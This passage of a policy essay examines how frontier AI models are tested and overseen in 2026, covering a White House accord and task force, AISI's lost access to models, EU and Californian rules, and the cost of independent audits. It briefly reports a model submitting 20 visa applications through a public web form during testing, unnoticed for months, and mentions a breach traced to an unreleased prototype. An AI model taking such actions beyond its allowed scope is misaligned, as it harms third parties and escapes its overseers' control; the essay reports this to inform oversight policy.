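On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way of meeting it.

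The government took a firmer line in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. None were processed. The next day a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must report and fix such incidents. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

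One of the applications dated from May, so the government learned of it about five months later. A reporting rule would have helped only if Anthropic had noticed the activity sooner, which depends on how well a company monitors its tests.

On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By mid-November it was discussing how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump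 AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

CISA, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from hackers, is not on the task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). This is odd because the June order gave CISA a part in designing the secret benchmark.

### AISI and the dispute over access

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers have let it test their models before release, and OpenAI has worked to fix jailbreaks that AISI found, but AISI can't delay a launch to check the fixes.

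In September 2026, AISI began to lose access to new models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) calls the request AISI's second blow of the month.

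The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before the models went to partners, and that the companies were American. This argument has some merit, because a model with Astra's abilities can find flaws in government software, and it is safer for fewer people to have it before those flaws are fixed.

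If the US government used its full 30 days and AISI then took the four weeks that the EU's code suggests, testing would take 58 days, about as long as the gap between Anthropic's recent frontier models. If both governments tested at the same time, they could finish in 30 days.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The request had been public for only 17 days, and AISI's riskiest hacking tests were on hold for the first week anyway.

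The reversal allows companies to share models with AISI but doesn't oblige them to. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, though a test published after a model's release doesn't prove that AISI had access to the model before release.

The episode showed that AISI depends on the goodwill of developers and of a foreign government. Washington's request had no obvious legal force, yet Anthropic appears to have followed it. A British law could compel companies that want to sell in Britain to cooperate, but an American developer might respond by releasing its best models elsewhere first. This may be one reason Britain is also seeking international rules. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government is preparing to call for international regulation and tougher security measures.

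### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk, including by red-teaming it. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. There are two exceptions:

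- The model is similar enough to one that the developer has already shown to be safe.
- The developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Because so few organisations can do this work, a developer could comply under the second exception by advertising for evaluators, finding them all busy and releasing the model without an outside test.

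Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model under the agreed conditions. This provides part of the safe harbour that American jailbreak researchers lack, but it protects only evaluators the developer has accepted.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

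The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge its willingness to use them against a large American developer.

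The Act's main weakness for frontier testing is that it applies only to models placed on the EU market, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to involve any.

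The law also covers models that are not released to the public. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. A developer could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, although a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might harm the company more than the fine itself.

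A bad test result has no automatic consequence under SB 53. The state can act if a company breaks the promises in its own framework, but a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats how much detail to require as one of the main choices California faces in applying the law. It also concludes that the state needs a stronger body of evaluators to verify companies' claims.

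According to Ziosi, California's law had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois by November 2026. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by calling for an annual independent audit.

An annual audit could catch lapses like the late evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in 2024, but it would do little to stop a dangerous release. If a developer produces a new frontier model every two months, about six will appear between audits. The audit could still deter a company from cutting corners, because the company would know that someone would later read its records.

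### The international network

Government testers from several countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Singapore, cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU is also a member. In July 2026 the network published a best-practice document for evaluations.

The network can't compel anyone to submit a model, but shared methods would help its members use one another's results. If AISI knew how many tokens an American test had allowed and how the testers had treated cheating, it could build on the result instead of repeating the test. This would be most useful when a developer gives a model to only one government.

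Cooperation is limited because the members want different things. NIST says the American centre's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU's testing rules are foreign regulations that apply mostly to American technology. The two sides may agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability and still disagree about what to do with the results.

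### Voluntary or mandatory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that tests go out of date faster than a legislature is likely to revise a law. If a law had required METR's January 2026 task suite by name, developers would now be spending money on a test that no longer measures how capable their best models are.

Companies may also be more open with a tester who can't punish them. The four companies that showed METR their internal models would probably have been more cautious if METR had been able to block a release. The executive order also includes the usual objection that heavy regulation would slow American innovation.

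The case for mandatory testing is that a voluntary system reveals the least about the developers that most need scrutiny. A careless company can refuse testing and gain ground on a careful one that accepts delays. Anthropic weakened its own commitments because of this disadvantage. Requiring every developer to undergo testing removes it.

AISI's loss of access adds to this case. AISI had staff, tools and experience, but it couldn't use them to test a model it couldn't get. It lost access after a single request by another government, despite years of successful cooperation.

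The risk that tests become outdated is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to leave evaluators' access to models voluntary. A law could require developers to give qualified evaluators a specified type and length of access before release, and to publish the outcome, while letting the evaluators choose the tasks. The EU's code comes fairly close to this.

The argument that a legal duty would make companies less open is harder to answer. Companies may provide only what the law requires, and METR learned some of the most useful things about Anthropic's monitoring from access that no law required. The law could make basic access compulsory and leave deeper work, such as embedded assessments, voluntary. Companies might still become more guarded about the voluntary work if they feared that the findings would reach the regulator.

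### Secret or public criteria

Testers have good reasons to keep the tasks in a hacking test secret. The tasks could leak into training data, and a realistic task may teach criminals how to attack real software. An intelligence agency may also know of unpublished flaws that private testers can't afford to buy, and it could use these in a test only if the test were classified.

Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for developers to adjust a model to score just below the level at which it would become a covered frontier model.

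The main danger of secrecy is that errors will go undetected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Mistakes are likely, since METR and AISI have both found faulty tasks in their own tests, and few people would be able to notice similar faults in the NSA's benchmark.

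Outsiders also cannot tell whether the standard stays the same. If the NSA designates one company's model and not a rival's, the first model may be stronger, or the agency may have moved the threshold. Tech Policy Press criticises the order for gaps in transparency and accountability. The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and the order sets no criteria for who gets it.

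The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and experience of the subject, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, would choose them, and they already work with the agencies they would be checking. They would be better placed to find technical errors than to challenge a decision made for political reasons.

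The government could also publish much more without revealing any tasks. OpenAI has published a definition of Critical hacking ability without telling developers which systems a tester will have the model attack. The NSA could likewise describe in words what a covered frontier model can do, and release the number of tasks, the token budget and the margin of error. Developers would find it hard to aim just below a threshold described this way, and outside experts could at least judge whether the test was large enough to support the decision.

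## What a large expansion would require, and the case against it

The slowest stage of the evaluation process limits how many evaluations a group can finish. A group that can build tasks for 30 evaluations a year, pay to run 50 and read the transcripts from 12 will finish 12, even if it doubles its computing budget.

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Few people are available to carry them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff testing frontier AI.

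### A year of thorough testing: an illustrative budget

Suppose outside evaluators tried to test every frontier model thoroughly for a year, under these assumptions:

- Four developers each produce a new frontier model every two months, or 24 models a year in total.
- Evaluators test each model in hacking, biology and automated AI research, with 100 tasks in each domain and five runs per task.
- Each run can use up to 250 million tokens and costs $50 on average. Both figures are five times those for AISI's hacking runs.
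- Evaluators rerun an older model each time for comparison, and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the runs.
- Every quarter, specialists add 40 new tasks per domain, each of which takes a person 40 hours. Three people complete each task to time it, and writing and checking it takes another 40 hours.
- Skilled work costs $300 an hour, and a person works 1,920 hours a year.

| Item | Calculation | Hours of skilled work | Cost |
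|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 24 models × 1,500 runs × $50, doubled for the older model, plus 20% | – | $4.3 million |
| New tasks | 480 tasks × 160 hours | 76,800 | $23.0 million |
| Set-up and elicitation | 24 models × 3 domains × 320 hours | 23,040 | $6.9 million |
| Reading transcripts | 24 models × 300 transcripts × 2 hours | 14,400 | $4.3 million |
| Red-teaming | 24 models × 640 hours | 15,360 | $4.6 million |
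| Staff on call for containment | 5 people | 9,600 | $2.9 million |
| Total | | 139,200 | $46 million |

The total comes to about 73 years of one person's work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR and Apollo Research together had at most about 70 staff at the start of 2026. Skilled labour makes up 91% of the cost, so cheaper tokens would save little.

The budget leaves out uplift studies, laboratories, managers and offices. If these doubled the cost, it would be $92 million. AISI alone receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, though this also funds other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put capital spending at the top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. The doubled budget would be less than 0.1% of the higher figure.

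### What money would not fix

If funding were available, access would be the first limit. One model's 1,500 runs could use up to 375 billion tokens, which could take 130 days if the developer allowed two million tokens a minute. Finishing in two weeks would require almost 19 million tokens a minute, and only the developer can allow that.

A shorter testing window also requires more people. Set-up, elicitation, reading and red-teaming take 2,200 hours per model. Fourteen people could do this work in 20 business days, but finishing in five would take 55. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. Testing all three in a week would have taken 165 people, a large share of those in the field. A developer that gives evaluators four weeks instead of one therefore helps them as much as a donor who quadruples their staff.

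Within a year or so, the supply of hard tasks would become the tightest limit. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be ten times as long after a year, and evaluators will need 400-hour tasks where 40-hour ones were enough. Having three people complete each of 480 such tasks would take 300 person-years and cost $173 million. More money could pay for more people, but each would still need ten weeks to finish a task. A year later the tasks would be 4,000 hours long, and timing a person on one would take two years.

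At that pace, evaluators could not keep using human completion times to measure the strongest models. They could build fewer tasks, estimate the times, or watch models work on real projects, but each option would be less precise. The expansion would extend human-timed testing by perhaps one or two years.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want independent organisations to audit frontier developers much as accountants audit listed companies. The auditors would see confidential information and check a company's security, internal use of AI and safety claims, as well as its models. This would give outsiders deeper access, at least at companies that agreed to it, but would need more skilled people than the field has. Several of the co-authors work for groups that might do the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal.

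One proposal describes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. Level 1 matches the best current practice, while levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Financial auditing shows what such a profession can do and how it can fail. Investors around the world rely on auditors who read companies' private records. But Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing much of that income if it challenged Enron, and it missed or ignored the fraud that brought the company down. The United States then tightened its rules on auditor independence, and a public board now inspects auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and overlooking details, and auditors still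 depend on their clients for income.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants over two years (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013). About half the plants hired their own pollution auditors, as usual. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year they also paid these auditors a bonus for accuracy.

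Auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they visited cut their pollution. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the state regulator adopted random assignment and rechecking in 2015.

The researchers also arranged for some plants to have about four government inspections a year instead of two. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because several steps remained between finding a violation and imposing any penalty. More frequent AI evaluations might likewise achieve little if nobody has to act on the results.

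The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than an AI evaluation, because pollution has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI. Leading companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none became too close to one company. Four companies would together contribute $40 million to $200 million, enough for most or all of the $46 million budget.

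A fund would free evaluators from depending on a single client or on unpredictable donations. It would not give them access to models, and a company that disliked its evaluation results could stop contributing unless the law required it to pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum get the fund started. But the Forum says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to use it.

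The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. This would stop participating companies from choosing a lenient auditor, but a careless developer could decline to opt in. Neutral assignment also requires several qualified evaluators for each kind of test. If only one group can run a demanding biology test, the clearinghouse must assign that group, and the developer has to wait if the group is busy.

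### Standards and public laboratories

METR, RAND and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its minimum standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access and publication. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), it also covers payment that depends on the outcome and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

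Readers can use such a standard to tell a test with good access from a hurried one, and evaluators can point to it when a developer offers poor terms. The standard doesn't add staff or tasks, and a developer can still choose an evaluator who asks for less.

Accreditation would go further by checking whether evaluators are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity, and suggest training academics to increase the supply of evaluators. They also want a body like the one that inspects American financial auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and bar auditors who do poor work. Such a body would address the risk of weak audits, but creating it may require a new law, and its inspectors would come from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators.

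The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. Clear requirements would make it harder for developers to claim that they could not find a qualified evaluator, which the EU's code accepts as a reason to go without one. But if the requirements were too strict, fewer evaluators would qualify, and the claim would be true more often.

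Governments could also use laboratories they already fund. The Federation of American Scientists lists MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute among the organizations that could assess the government's standards for secret hacking tests. This would add independent technical staff but take more time and money, and it would not oblige developers to hand over unreleased models.

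The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new Commerce Department laboratory for unclassified work. Unlike an ordinary government office, it could compete with industry on pay. This would ease the government's hiring problem, but it might do so partly by hiring people away from METR, Apollo and similar groups.

### Tests that cannot prove safety

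Some critics object to the purpose of the expansion rather than its cost. They argue that no number of tests can show that a model is safe, even though a single test can show that it is dangerous. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point about developers' promises to outside evaluators, arguing that access does not ensure that evaluators learn anything useful.

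This is a good argument against safety certificates but a weaker one against testing, because a developer can act on the dangers a test finds. OpenAI tightened its security in August when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A test can do harm if people relax too much after a model passes it. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, a test identifies six of those 10, and safeguards prevent three-quarters of the harm from any model that has them. The table counts the harm from one dangerous model without safeguards as 1.

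| Policy | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No test, safeguards on every model | 2.5 |
| Test, safeguards only on models found dangerous | 5.5 |
| Test, safeguards on every model, no release of those found dangerous | 1.0 |

In this example, testing cuts the harm by 60% if developers keep the safeguards on models that pass, but more than doubles it if they drop them. Developers should therefore be slow to remove safeguards in response to a reassuring result, especially if the test was short.

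Certification can also obscure who did the checking. Brundage and colleagues note that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI audit that relied on a developer's own results could similarly mislead the public, unless the auditors disclosed which results they had checked themselves.

A large official programme would also give developers more reason to train for its tests. Keeping the tasks private helps, but perhaps not always. In a market that Dave and colleagues simulated with six developers and 13 benchmarks, private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so the result is not a forecast, but it is a reason to check official tests against real use.

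### Delay

Each week of testing before release delays people's access to a better model, including people who would use it to repair software or do medical research. However, a fixed delay does less harm than it may seem. If models are released every two months and testing holds each one back by four weeks, the public still gets a new model every two months.

Testing slows development more if it also delays internal use. If researchers need each model to build the next, a four-week wait could lengthen the interval between models from 60 days to 88, and a company would produce about four models a year instead of six. Some people would welcome the slower pace. A rule that applied to all companies would at least keep careful ones from falling behind because they alone waited.

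Companies could also put less effort into auditing each model and more into auditing their own procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit. Audits of models cost the most, go out of date fastest and cause the most delay. Audits of governance, which check matters such as who can stop a release, are cheap and stay valid longer, but they cannot show whether a model can build a weapon. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s.

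Governments face a similar choice about when to make testing compulsory. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says that acting too early could entrench policies that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed. A law that guarantees access without prescribing the tests reduces the risk of entrenchment.

### More people with access

More evaluators mean more accounts, laptops and people through which a model or its secrets could leak. If each organisation with access had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be 10% with five organisations and 45% with thirty.

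Developers could limit the risk by giving only a few accredited groups deep access, on company equipment, and letting everyone else work with public models. But this would concentrate the most important work in the groups that are already the busiest and make them attractive targets for thieves. Security concerns therefore limit how far access can widen, though they don't apply to longer testing windows or higher usage caps for evaluators who already have access.

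### Spending the money on safeguards instead

There is a good case that some of the money would do more good if spent on safeguards and monitoring. AISI found that how well a model resists jailbreaks depends mainly on how much effort its developer puts into defending it. Another benchmark would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but better monitoring and a rule that staff must stop a suspicious test might have.

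Developers still need tests to know which safeguards a model requires and whether they work. The useful comparison is between the benefit of one more test and that of one more safeguard. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, measuring it more precisely would have changed little, and the money would have been better spent on defences. AISI reports that France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision a result would inform.

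The illustrative budget is about $1.9 million per model. If a correct warning would prevent $1 billion of harm, the tests are worth their cost when there is more than a 0.2% chance that they give the developer a correct warning it would otherwise have missed, and that the developer acts on it. The chance seems likely to be that high for a model much stronger than its predecessors, but much less likely to be for a minor update. Testing all 24 models equally would therefore waste money that evaluators could spend on longer tests of the few that matter most.

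Incident response is a poor substitute for prevention when nobody can undo the harm, as with a pathogen that has already spread. For such dangers, the money has to be spent on tests and safeguards before release.
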